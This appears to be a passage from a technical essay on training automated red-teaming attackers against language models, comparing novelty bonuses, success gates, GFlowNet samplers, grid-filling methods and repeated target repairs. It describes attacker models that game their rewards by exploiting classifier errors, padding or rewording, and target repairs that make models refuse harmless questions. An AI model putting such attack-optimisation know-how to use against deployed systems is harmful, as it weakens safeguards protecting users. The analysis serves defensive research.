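Giving the bonus only for successful attacks removes the reward for nonsense, but it also weakens the reward for searching. In this example, a search now earns 0.02 × (1 + 0.9w) on average and a variant earns 0.80 × (1 + 0.1w). The variant earns more at any weight w, because searches succeed one fortieth as often and their successes are only nine times as novel. Searching could earn more only if the novelty score for near-duplicate variants were below 0.0225, and even then the weight would have to be very large.

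### Comparing each attack with all earlier ones

Hong and colleagues took their bonus from curiosity-driven exploration, a branch of reinforcement learning that pays an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their attacker maximises the average of

R − b × log(p(x)/p0(x)) − wE × log p(x) + w1 × B1(x) + w2 × B2(x)

R is the toxicity of the target's answer, and the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The third term, the entropy bonus, is larger for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write. B1 is the negative of the attack's word overlap with earlier attacks, and B2 is the negative of its cosine similarity to them, so less similar attacks get a higher reward.

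The entropy bonus doesn't take earlier attacks into account, so an attacker could earn it by choosing at random among the same few attacks throughout training. B1 and B2 compare each attack with everything the attacker has written so far, so repeating an attack should reduce its bonus.

The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, tiny even at the time. In one task, it added a few words to the start of a film review to make another GPT-2 model continue it in a toxic way. It succeeded about as often as an attacker trained without the bonuses, and its attacks were more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also produced more successful attacks than the other methods. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective attacks were harder to find in this task, so exploration helped more. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning and did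 not affect variety in wording. All three bonuses together gave the most variety.

They then attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic answers. Its developers had measured a toxicity rate of 0% on a fixed set of prompts, but the curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose answers the classifier scored as toxic. One of the four examples in the main text asks for the most important thing a child can do for a parent, and the model replies that the question is incoherent. This answer is unhelpful but hardly toxic, yet the classifier gave it an 85% probability of toxicity. At least some of the 196 prompts therefore seem to exploit the classifier's mistakes. A novelty bonus doesn't prevent this, because it rewards finding varied classifier errors as much as finding varied weaknesses in the model.

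### Varied goals first, then varied style

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the problem in two. They first had a language model produce thousands of goals for the attacker, either by inventing them or rewriting prompts from an existing collection. Each goal came with its own grading question. If the goal is to get an explanation of embezzlement, the question is whether the text explains in detail how to embezzle money, and the grader's probability of answering yes becomes a reward.

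They then trained an attacker to make five attempts at each goal. After every attempt, a message tells the attacker whether it succeeded and whether the attack was too similar to earlier ones. From the second attempt on, attempt t earns a style bonus based on

D(t) = 1 − the highest similarity between attempt t and any earlier attempt at the same goal

The bonus formula compares the embeddings of attacks after removing the goal from them, and it uses the highest similarity to any earlier attempt rather than the average. An attacker that copies one earlier attempt therefore loses its bonus, even if the attack is unlike all the others.

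Instead of adding the parts of the reward, they multiply them:

reward = success × similarity to an example × style bonus × length factor

The attacker's instructions include an example attack for the goal. Keeping the first attempt close to this example helps keep attacks on different goals distinct. In later attempts, the style bonus replaces the factor for closeness to the example.

When the scores are multiplied, a low score on any one part greatly reduces the reward. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for style earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for both earns 0.36. If the scores were added, the two would earn 1.0 and 1.2, leaving much less incentive to switch from the first kind of attack to the second.

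The researchers trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, three times for each method. The table shows average results when the attackers tried to obtain unsafe answers.

| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.21 |
| Separate goals and examples, no bonus for later attempts | 89% | 0.31 |
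| Same, with a bonus for any difference from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.38 |
| Same, with a bonus for difference in style | 79% | 0.48 |

The attacker trained with the style bonus had nearly ten times the style diversity of the one trained on success alone, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. Results varied between runs by 13 points for the style bonus and 42 for the curiosity bonus, so the smaller differences in success rate may be due to chance. The measure of style diversity also removes goals in the same way as the style bonus, which favours the attacker trained on that bonus.

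The separate goals worked less well than they appear to in the table. When the researchers judged success by each goal's own question, the two attackers with a bonus for later attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, and the one without it 15%. During training, the success score was the average of the scores from the goal's grader and a general moderation classifier. The attackers mostly learned to satisfy the classifier, so they obtained unsafe answers but often not the ones requested. Multiplying the two scores instead might have prevented this, for the same reason the researchers multiplied the other parts of the reward.

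The problem did not arise in their second task, which had no general classifier to exploit. The attacker hid instructions in web pages or tool results that the target would read, and success depended only on the goal's grader. With the style bonus, the attacker succeeded 35% of the time and had a style diversity of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 without any bonus for later attempts. Both differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

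### Success as a minimum requirement

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to tune the novelty weights to keep novelty from dominating the reward. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid a fixed balance by requiring attacks to succeed. They argue that red-teamers have little reason to prefer an attack with a harmfulness score of 0.96 to one with 0.83. The scores come from an imperfect classifier, and a person might rank the two attacks in the opposite order.

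Their attacker maximises novelty on condition that the average harmfulness score H stays at or above a threshold h. A similar condition requires the attacks to be readable. Leaving out that condition and the terms shared with the curiosity method, training maximises the average of

N(x) + v × (H(x) − h)

and adjusts v as it goes. When the average score is below the threshold, v rises and success counts for more. When the average is above it, v falls and the attacker can concentrate on novelty. At any given moment the attacker still receives a weighted sum of success and novelty, but the training sets the weight.

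The condition applies to the average, so individual attacks can fail and still earn the novelty bonus. In principle, an attacker could meet the threshold by repeating attacks that reliably work and use its other attempts for unusual attacks that fail.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the comparison with earlier attacks. The curiosity bonus uses an attack's average similarity to the whole history, so each new attack affects the bonus less as the history grows. Suppose the history holds 10,000 attacks, a typical attack has an average similarity of 0.5 to them, and one outlier has an average similarity of 0.1. After the attacker repeats the outlier 100 times, its average similarity is still about 0.11. The attacker would have to repeat it 8,000 times to raise that average to 0.5.

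Zhao and colleagues observed this kind of repetition in the curiosity-driven attacker. Their remedy is to compare an attack only with its k nearest neighbours, the k earlier attacks most similar to it:

N(x) = −(1/k) × sum of the cosine similarities between x and its k nearest neighbours

If k is 10, ten repeats of the outlier are enough to bring its novelty to the minimum, however long the history is.

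DiveR-CT's attacks scored higher than those of earlier methods on several measures of variety, across a range of success rates. Targets trained on its attacks also became more resistant, which is better evidence of useful variety than a score based on the attacks' text. The attacker was less prone to exploiting the harmfulness classifier, as expected when a higher harmfulness score earns no extra reward.

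### Rare strategies and distance, behind a gate

The CoFiBreak reward, published in October 2026, combines several of these ideas. Song and colleagues train an attacker that writes 28 conversations for each harmful request, each made up of several messages to the target. GRPO rescales each part of the reward by the group's average and spread, and the training then adds the parts:

A = A(success) + 0.7 × A(strategy) + 0.21 × A(batch) + 0.21 × A(history)

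Only correctly formatted conversations that score above 0.45 can earn the last three parts of the reward, which are for diversity. The others receive zero for all three. The score is a × (c + d)/2, where a judge rates the target's final answer from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the request (a), how far it complies with something harmful (c) and how detailed it is (d).

The strategy part rewards techniques that are rare in the group. A language model labels each message with any of seven broad strategies that it uses. Let p_k be strategy k's share of the labels in one conversation, and let m_k be the average of that share over all conversations in the group that passed the gate. The conversation's score is

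S = −sum of p_k × log m_k − 0.3 × (−sum of p_k × log p_k)

The first sum is large when the conversation uses strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. The second sum is the entropy of the conversation's own labels, and subtracting part of it favours conversations that concentrate on fewer strategies.

Suppose 21 of the 28 conversations pass the gate, 20 using only role-play and one using only encoding. Each role-play conversation scores −log(20/21), or about 0.05, and the encoding conversation scores −log(1/21), or about 3.04. Rescaling turns these scores into −0.22 and 4.47. If success were scored as yes or no, every success would also receive 0.58. Without the distance parts, the total reward would then be about 3.7 for the encoding conversation and about 0.4 for each role-play conversation.

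One unusual success is therefore worth about nine ordinary ones, a much stronger incentive than a small fixed bonus. An attack with a 2% chance of success would still not be worth trying, because each failure in this example receives −1.7.

The two distance parts compare embeddings after removing the request. The batch part is 1 minus the highest similarity to any other conversation in the group that passed the gate, so two near-copies both score near zero on it. The history part is 1 minus the average similarity to the 16 nearest conversations from recent training steps. Since those conversations cover many requests, the history part discourages the attacker from using one template for every request.

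The closest comparison for the whole design is SEMA, an attacker built on the same model with the same kind of success reward but no diversity bonus. Song and colleagues tested both attackers' conversations on two models that neither attacker had trained against. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

| Target | Requests | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
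| Claude Opus 4.6 | AdvBench | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HarmBench | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | AdvBench | 26.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | HarmBench | 23.3% | 35.2% |

CoFiBreak's attacker did better in three of the four comparisons. This fits the idea that an attacker with more varied attacks is more likely to have one that works on an unfamiliar target. However, the two attackers came from separate projects, so other differences in training may have contributed.

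### Removing the gate

Song and colleagues tested the parts of their reward by changing one at a time and retraining. They ran five attacks on each of 30 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in training. In this test, they measured variety as half the average cosine distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, without removing the request from the embeddings.

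| Version of the reward | Success of a single attack | At least one success in five | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, gate at 0.45 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No gate | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
| Gate at 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.270 |
| Gate at 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.268 |
| No strategy part | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No distance parts | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Batch distance only | 59.3% | 86.7% | 0.223 |
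| History distance only | 54.0% | 83.3% | 0.214 |
| Request not removed | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |

Without the gate, variety rose from 0.259 to 0.321, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 66.7% to 41.3% (from 100 of 150 to 62). The variety score covers all five attacks on a request, including the failures, so some of the extra variety probably came from attacks that failed. The loss looks smaller if a tester needs only one success per request, since the number of requests with at least one success fell by only two out of 30.

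The choice of attacks can't explain a drop as large as 38 successes, though a different training run might have given a different figure. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The gate at 0.6 gave a lower success rate than the gate at 0.45, although a stricter gate should favour success. Either the stricter gate left too few conversations to learn from, or results vary by about ten points by chance.

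Even with the gate, rewarding variety can lower the success rate. When Song and colleagues roughly doubled the weight of all the bonuses, the share of requests with at least one success in five attempts fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. With a strategy weight of 1 and a batch weight of 0.4, only 36.0% of single attacks succeeded, fewer than with no gate.

One reason may be how the gate interacts with the rescaling. A conversation that fails the gate receives zero for diversity, while an ordinary conversation that passes receives a negative score because others in its group are more unusual. A common attack that scores 0.46 can therefore earn less than the same attack at 0.44. Heavier bonuses increase this penalty for barely succeeding. The researchers did not test this explanation.

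The gate also switches off the bonuses against difficult targets, because no conversation in a group receives a diversity bonus unless at least two pass. With a 2% success rate and 28 conversations per group, about eight groups in nine would receive no bonus. This probably mattered little in training because Llama 3.1 8B is easy to attack, but a developer who trained an attacker directly against a well-defended model would get little from the bonus at the start.

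The right weights also depend on the attacker. With the same weights, an attacker built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 78.0% of single attacks but had a variety of only 0.193. A 3-billion-parameter version succeeded in 44.0% and had a variety of 0.224.

### Gains on new goals and collapsed training

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published by NVIDIA researchers in April 2026, tests a diversity bonus on goals that the attacker had not seen in training. The training goals included insults, profanity and threats. The new goals included malware and code that depends on nonexistent software packages.

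An attack earns a larger bonus the less similar it is, on average, to a fixed set of reference attacks that the untrained attacker, Qwen3-8B, wrote. In one training setting, the bonus slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised success on new goals. The successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained model. Developers would want this result because an attacker that has learned several approaches should adapt better to an unfamiliar goal.

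In another setting, the researchers added the same bonus to the configuration that had worked best without it, and the attacker's success on the training goals fell to almost nothing. They could not explain the drop and lacked the computing power to investigate it.

One possible reason is that the researchers gave success and diversity equal weight and don't mention requiring an attack to succeed before it gets the bonus, so unusual failures could have received it. The reward for a successful attack may also have been too small. The researchers report it as 0.2 in these experiments but as 1.0 elsewhere in the paper. If 0.2 is correct, an attack could easily have gained more reward by being different than by succeeding.

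Another weakness of the fixed reference set is that it never includes the trained attacker's own output, so an attacker that finds one successful attack far from the references can repeat it indefinitely and receive the full bonus each time. Adding recent attacks to the set, as the other designs do, would prevent this. The attacker does not always exploit this weakness, as the successful run shows.

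### Collecting the bonus without finding anything new

A gate stops an attacker from earning the bonus with strange text that fails, but only if the judge can detect the failure. The NVIDIA researchers saw a judge miss such failures in early experiments with a simple malware detector, which checked only whether the answer contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes". Any number of differently worded requests for harmless scripts would pass a gate based on that detector. The researchers found little of this behaviour after switching to many goals and having a language model judge each one by a list of five questions. Beutel and colleagues also have the impression that narrower graders are harder to exploit, but they call their evidence anecdotal.

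Padding is another easy way to make an attack look different. Beutel and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor that leaves it unchanged for short attacks and cuts it by up to half for long ones. They limited the cut to half because a factor near zero would bring the whole reward close to zero and disrupt training. Padding could therefore still raise an attacker's reward if it more than doubled the style bonus.

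An attacker can also earn the bonus by keeping its technique and changing the topic. The simplest remedy is to assign the request and compare only attacks on that request, so that a new topic earns nothing. This fails if the judge accepts harmful answers on other topics, as happened with the moderation classifier. A bonus that compares attacks across requests needs embeddings with the request removed. In Song and colleagues' test, skipping the removal lowered variety from 0.259 to 0.220, even though the test compared only attacks on the same request. Topic differences probably then made up so much of the history part that the attacker had less reason to vary anything else.

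Rewording is hardest to prevent when the bonus measures word overlap, because the attacker can earn it just by replacing words. Song and colleagues replaced their embedding distances with two measures of word overlap. Variety hardly changed, at 0.253 and 0.260, but the success rate of a single attack fell from 66.7% to 51.3% with one measure and 60.7% with the other. The attacker may have spent effort on wording that didn't help its attacks, though these differences are close to what chance could produce. Embeddings reduce the bonus for rewording but don't eliminate it, since a reworded attack rarely gets exactly the same vector.

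Strategy labels are a stronger defence against rewording, because a new wording of the same trick should keep the same label. But they create another loophole, because a conversation can earn the full bonus by using a different strategy in only one message. In the earlier example with 20 role-play conversations, suppose the unusual conversation consists of four role-play messages and one that uses encoding. Its score before rescaling is 0.79 instead of 3.04, but after rescaling it still receives 4.47, because it is the only conversation that stands out and rescaling stretches any difference. It would lose the full bonus only if another conversation in the group used encoding more thoroughly.

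Song and colleagues chose to label messages separately so that an attacker could add a neglected strategy without giving up the one that works. Their judge does not check whether the added message helped the attack succeed. A developer could check by deleting the message and running the conversation again, but this would require more calls to the target. An entirely new technique that fits none of the seven strategies on the fixed list gets no strategy bonus and can earn only the smaller distance bonuses.

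These loopholes help explain why a higher diversity score does not always come with new kinds of attack. The curiosity bonus produced attacks that looked much the same to Beutel and colleagues, despite a higher diversity score. The NVIDIA researchers expected their bonus to make attacks more creative, but when they read the results, they could not identify any features missing from attacks produced without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' bonus for random openings likewise changed the setting of the attacks but not the technique.

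The NVIDIA result is the least clear of the three, because the attacker also became more successful on new goals. The attacker may have learned to vary its attacks in ways that affect the target but that a reader does not notice, or it may have overfitted less to the training goals. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could repair the target against attacks from the version without the bonus, then test which attacks from the version with the bonus still work.

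## Paying for new ground and withdrawing pay for known weaknesses

A distance bonus rewards unusual text, so a reworded old attack can still earn part of the bonus. Developers have instead tried rewarding a finder for reaching untested parts of the target, training it to use attacks in proportion to their reward, and ending rewards for weaknesses they already know about.

### Rewarding new code

Greybox fuzzers such as AFL track which parts of a program each run reaches, without fully analysing the program. When an altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes, even if nothing went wrong in that run.

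Suppose a program crashes only when the first three bytes of a file have particular values. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all three at random succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes it run new code. A fuzzer that keeps those inputs needs about 256 attempts per byte, or 768 in total, provided it always changes the right byte. If it were rewarded only for crashes, it would get no feedback until it had guessed all three. A reward for new code is also harder to game than a reward for new text, because a file of random bytes counts as new text but usually fails the first check.

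Most altered inputs still follow a few common paths, so some fuzzers put more effort into rare ones. Other things being equal, AFLFast sets the number of variants it makes from a saved input in proportion to

2^s / f

up to a fixed limit. Here s is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen that input, and f is the number of inputs so far that followed the same path. Suppose the fuzzer has chosen two inputs three times each. If 8,000 inputs followed the first one's path and 4 followed the second's, the second gets 2,000 times as many variants, unless it reaches the limit.

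Entropic, a method in the fuzzer libFuzzer, favours saved inputs whose variants spread evenly over many rarely reached parts of the program. It measures this spread by entropy, which is 0 if all the variants reach the same part and log 4, about 1.39, if they are split equally among four parts.

### Covered code and bugs found

Running a line of code once does not test it thoroughly. For example, a function that divides by a number from an input file may fail only when that number is zero. A fuzzer guided only by new coverage credits the first file that reaches the division, whatever number it contains, and gives no credit to later files that change only the number.

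Coverage is useful for guiding a search but is a poor basis for rewards, because a fuzzer can reach new code without finding a new bug. In the firmware study by Duong and colleagues, a fuzzer did this by exploiting a bug it had already found. In the experiment by Klees and colleagues, AFLFast's focus on rare paths led it to many more supposedly unique crashes than AFL, but not clearly more bugs.

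Researchers who attack language models lack even this guide, because a model runs much the same computation for every prompt. They have to define for themselves what counts as new ground.

### Keeping the best attack in each cell

Quality-diversity search divides possible solutions into a grid and looks for a good one in each cell. MAP-Elites, the best-known version, picks a stored solution, alters it, tests the result and assigns it to a cell. The new solution stays if the cell is empty or if it beats the one already there. Rainbow Teaming applies this method to attacks, with a grid of harmful topics and attack styles, and uses a language model to make the alterations.

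The table shows a small invented grid with two topics and two styles. The last column gives the increase in the grid's total score.

| Attack | Cell | Score | What happens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, role play | 0.60 | Fills the cell | 0.60 |
| 2 | Fraud, role play | 0.80 | Replaces attack 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Hacking, role play | 0.70 | Fills the cell | 0.70 |
| 4 | Fraud, role play | 0.75 | Search discards it | 0 |
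| 5 | Fraud, slang | 0.30 | Fills the cell | 0.30 |
| 6 | Hacking, slang | 0.50 | Fills the cell | 0.50 |

If the finder's reward is the increase, its three role-play attacks on fraud earn a total of 0.80. The total reward for any cell cannot exceed 1, however many variants the finder submits.

But suppose that the target mishandles very long prompts, and that every attack except attack 4 worked only because it was long. One repair would then stop the attacks in all four cells. Attack 4 was short and exploited a separate weakness, but the search discarded it because attack 2 scored 0.05 higher. The grid therefore contains four successful attacks that exploit the same weakness and no example of the other one.

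Adding prompt length as a third axis would separate the two weaknesses. It would also double the number of cells, and the developer would have to suspect before the search began that length mattered.

### Training attackers to fill a grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train attackers to fill such a grid. Theirs has 14 harmful topics and 11 styles, which gives 154 cells. They divide the styles among four attackers built on GPT-2 and assign a cell for each attempt. The reward is

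toxicity score × probability of the assigned topic × probability of the assigned style

where judge models supply all three numbers. A successful attack in the wrong style therefore earns little. If the judge gives the assigned style a probability of 0.1, the reward cannot exceed 0.1.

The attackers also learn from stored attacks. Each cell has its own store, and when it is full, a new attack enters only if it scores higher than the worst one there. Every 400 training steps, the researchers check which styles each attacker produces most and reassign the styles accordingly.

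The table compares this method with others on Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage is the share of cells with at least one attack, and the total score is the sum of each cell's best toxicity score. Ruby Teaming is Rainbow Teaming with an added memory of earlier attacks, and REINFORCE is reinforcement learning without a reward for variety.

| Method | Coverage | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 |
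| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 45.5 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 102.2 |

An attack can fill a cell even if it fails, so 96% coverage does not mean that 96% of the combinations work. The average score per filled cell was about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet attacker, so the new method's whole advantage came from filling more cells. Its training also rewarded it for matching the same grid that the researchers used to score it. To check that it hadn't merely learned how one model labels styles, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel them. The new method's total fell to 96.2, still well ahead of the GFlowNet attacker's 71.7.

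That check kept the same 11 styles, and the researchers leave the effect of choosing other axes to future work. They also observe that attackers can usually reuse a style on new topics easily. One weakness to role play could therefore fill 14 cells, so there may be far more filled cells than weaknesses.

An experiment in *Stable-GFlowNet* suggests that a grid can miss a lot. The researchers trained a small target to refuse attacks found by Rainbow Teaming, which cut the success rate of that method's attacks from 66.1% to 1.8%. Attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker still succeeded 64.1% of the time, and those from the paper's own attacker 83.2%. One possible reason is that the grid is fixed, so training on examples from it may not prepare the target for attacks outside it. The paper mentions the grid only to explain the reverse result, that Rainbow Teaming's attacks did poorly against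 targets trained on other methods' attacks. Another possible reason is that the training set contained too few successful examples from some cells.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, learns to produce outputs with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used this method to train attackers. The probability of attack x should be

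p(x) = R(x) / Z, with R(x) = exp(L(x)/β) × p0(x)^(1/γ)

L(x) is the average logarithm of the toxicity score over several answers from the target. As before, p0(x) is the probability that the starting model writes the attack, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constants β and γ control how much toxicity and natural wording count.

This distribution can be almost as narrow as the one that ordinary training aims for. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two attacks, and the answers to them always score 0.9 and 0.6. The attacker should then use them in the ratio (0.9/0.6)^(1/β), which is 1.5 to 1 when β is 1, about 58 to 1 when β is 0.1, and about 4 × 10^17 to 1 when β is 0.01. Lee and colleagues tried values across this range, and the GFlowNet attacker lost either much of its variety or much of its success.

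The training method does help with attacks that disappear by chance. It minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is now the attacker's current probability of writing x, and training also has to estimate Z. The expression is zero for every attack only when the attacker has the intended distribution. Training can calculate it for any attack whose reward it knows, including a stored one that the attacker no longer writes. If that attack has become too rare, training on it raises its probability again.

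Only 11.6% of the resulting attacks worked on Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they went back to the attacker's starting model and trained it to imitate all the stored attacks that were toxic and natural enough, weighting each equally. This raised the success rate to 85.2%. The attacks also succeeded 23% to 77% of the time on ten other models. A REINFORCE attacker that wrote almost the same prompt every time succeeded 98.5% of the time on Gemma-2b-it but never on nine of those ten models.

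### How variants take up the probability

A GFlowNet assigns probability to individual prompts, so a weakness's share depends on how many prompts expose it. It equals

sum of R(x) over all attacks that expose the weakness / Z

Suppose 1,000 prompts expose one weakness, 10 expose another, and all have the same reward. The attacker will use the first weakness 99% of the time. Doubling the reward for the second would raise its share of attempts to only about 2%. A developer could correct this by dividing each prompt's reward by its number of variants, but that requires knowing which prompts are variants of each other.

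The second training stage does not solve the problem, because it gives equal weight to each stored prompt rather than to each weakness. The factor p0(x) can make the problem worse by favouring prompts the starting model tends to write.

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, an ordinary GFlowNet attacker wrote 1,024 attacks, of which 93.8% succeeded. The successful attacks formed about 18 clusters when grouped by embedding similarity, or about 54 attacks per cluster. An attacker trained with PPO, which maximises reward, had a similar success rate but only three clusters. Sampling in proportion to reward therefore increased variety, but still produced many similar attacks.

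The paper's improved version produced 134 clusters with a success rate of 92.6%. It compares attacks in pairs, which removes the need to estimate Z because the ratio of two attacks' probabilities should equal the ratio of their rewards. It ignores pairs whose rewards are too close to tell apart reliably. Another change replaces the factor p0(x) with a minimum standard for readable text, so that likely prompts no longer earn more than unlikely ones. Tested separately, that change raised the older training method from 14 clusters to 67. An attacker trained this way should still use a weakness more often if more prompts expose it.

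In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied the two-stage method to newer small models. In one comparison, the attacker's success rate rose from 8% to 79% after the two stages, and the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, which they still consider too high.

### Blocking rewards for recorded prompts

Another option is to stop rewarding an attack once the attacker has found it. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), from Korea University, describes *Defender*, which blocks the reward for prompts already discovered. The highest-reward prompt therefore keeps changing, and the attacker has to keep searching. The paper also describes *Teamplay*, which trains two attackers together and rewards them for having different output probabilities. It reports that Defender and Teamplay made existing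 attackers more varied and more effective.

How well blocking works depends on what counts as the same prompt. If the record blocks only exact matches, changing one word restores the full reward. Blocking similar prompts as well requires a similarity measure and a threshold, so it has the same difficulties as a distance bonus.

Blocking can also make a trained attacker forget techniques. Training no longer reinforces an attack that earns no reward, so the final attacker may be able to use fewer techniques than it discovered along the way. The developer should therefore save every successful attack during training and not rely on the final attacker to reproduce them.

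### Repairing the target and continuing

If the developer repairs the target, variants of the old attack stop working and no longer earn the ordinary success reward. Much as in the fix test, the repair separates these variants from new attacks, so no one has to measure how similar they are.

The repair has to be broad enough to stop altered versions of known attacks too. In the invented example from the first section, variants succeed in 80% of attempts and searches in 2%. A repair as effective as the best filter tested by Peng and colleagues would cut the success rate of familiar variants to about 0.3%, but altered versions of the same attacks would still succeed about 5% of the time. The attacker would therefore earn more from altered versions than from searching, at least until the next repair.

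Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, built repeated repairs into training. They began with a GFlowNet attacker whose sample prompts were mostly different ways of asking how to find out where someone lives. Their method works as follows:

1. The attacker trains for 1,000 steps against the current target, and the system saves the successful attacks.
2. The target writes refusals to all the attacks saved so far and trains on them.
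3. The attacker returns to its starting state and loses its store of attacks for training, while the system keeps its own full collection.
4. The cycle repeats until the attacker has trained for 5,000 steps in all, with four repairs along the way.

The researchers trained a final attacker on the attacks from all five rounds. Its sample prompts covered six of the judge's 11 categories of harm, while the ordinary GFlowNet attacker's sample prompts all fell into one. Variety increased with each round and levelled off after the fifth.

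Yun and colleagues compared the two attackers by training copies of each target to refuse one attacker's prompts, then testing those copies with the other attacker's prompts. The table shows how often these prompts still worked.

| Target | Active Attacks, after training against GFlowNet | GFlowNet, after training against Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
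| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |

The two figures in the first row, 0.07% and 31.28%, come from different attackers facing differently trained targets, so they are not a before-and-after comparison, although the paper's summary presents them as a more than 400-fold improvement. The 31.28% is also an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points.

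A fairer comparison tests both attackers on the same targets. Active Attacks succeeded 55% of the time against targets trained to resist a REINFORCE attacker, averaged over the four models, while the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 37% of the time. Against targets trained to resist an attacker with a novelty bonus, the rates were 49% and 39%. On the original targets, Active Attacks did slightly worse than the GFlowNet attacker, at 89% compared with 97%. Active Attacks seems to find weaknesses that the other attackers miss, but its advantage is far smaller than 400-fold.

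In Tava's experiments, training the target alongside the attacker only delayed the narrowing. The repairs to the target were small, and the attacker kept what it had learned. Yun and colleagues used larger repairs and also reset the attacker. Their comparisons don't separate the effects of these two changes, so resetting the attacker may account for some of the added variety.

### The cost of repeated repairs

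In the *Active Attacks* experiments, the four repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22 and a half hours of training, or 5.8%. Each repair took roughly 20 minutes on average, and the target had only 1.5 billion parameters. Repairing a much larger target would take more compute, and a developer who intends to release the repaired version would need to check it for new faults.

Resetting also has a drawback, because the attacker must relearn how to attack in every round. The total number of steps is fixed, so each round gets only a fifth of them, and a weakness that takes more than 1,000 steps to find could remain undiscovered.

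Repairs can also make the target refuse harmless questions. One sample prompt from *Active Attacks* asks for the usual treatment for tetanus, which the judge classed as harmful specialist advice. Training the target to refuse such questions would make it less useful without removing a real danger. After the repairs, the target did about as well as before on six general tests, but these measured knowledge and reasoning rather than how often it refused harmless questions.

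An overly broad repair also distorts the search. If the target starts refusing every medical question, the attacker can no longer get a reward for other weaknesses involving medicine, so the search isn't directed toward them. Those weaknesses may return when the developer relaxes the refusals. Developers can reduce this risk by testing each repair on harmless questions that resemble the attacks and rejecting it if refusals rise too much.

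In software, leaving a known bug unrepaired can limit how much a fuzzer tests the code beyond it. Suppose a known bug crashes 95% of the runs that reach a certain function. Out of a million such runs, only 50,000 continue to the later code. Withholding payment for the crash does not get the other 950,000 past the bug, whereas a correct repair would let the fuzzer test the later code up to 20 times as often.

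A quick workaround can end the run just before the faulty operation, which stops the duplicate crashes but leaves the code after it as hard to reach as before. A proper repair takes more work and can introduce new bugs, so the developer should rerun the old crashing inputs and save the original version of the program. If a later crash occurs only in the repaired version, the repair may have caused it or exposed an older bug that the first crash had hidden.

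## Payment rules for duplicate findings

Fixing the target stops old attacks from earning rewards, but often nobody can fix it while the finder is still working. The developer then has to decide how much the second, tenth or hundredth finding in a group of near-duplicates should earn, even though some findings may be grouped incorrectly.

### Five rules applied to twelve findings

Suppose a finder submits ten variants that expose weakness A, one finding that exposes B and one that exposes C. Under flat pay, each finding earns 1, for a total of 12. If only the first finding for each weakness is paid, the total is 3. The total is also 3 if findings that expose the same weakness split a single payment, in which case each variant of A earns 0.1.

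Under a milder rule, the payment falls as the group grows. The nth finding in a group earns 1/√n, so the variants of A earn 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on, down to 0.32. Under a harsher rule, only first finds earn anything, and an accuracy factor then reduces the total:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of correct submissions, and every duplicate counts as an error. Three of the twelve submissions are correct, so r is 0.25, the factor is 0.684 and the total is 2.05.

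The last column of the table shows the totals if the grouping tool mistakenly splits the variants of A into four groups, two with three findings each and two with two each.

| Rule | Total | Added by an eleventh variant of A | Total if A is split into four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| First find only | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Credit shared within a group | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Pay falling as 1/√n | 7.02 | 0.30 | 9.98 |
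| First find only, with accuracy factor | 2.05 | −0.10 | 5.63 |

Under flat pay, a finder that has submitted ten variants has reason to submit an eleventh. If only first finds earn anything or a group shares its credit, the eleventh neither raises nor lowers the finder's pay, so the finder has no reason to check for duplicates before submitting. Only the accuracy factor gives it a reason to check.

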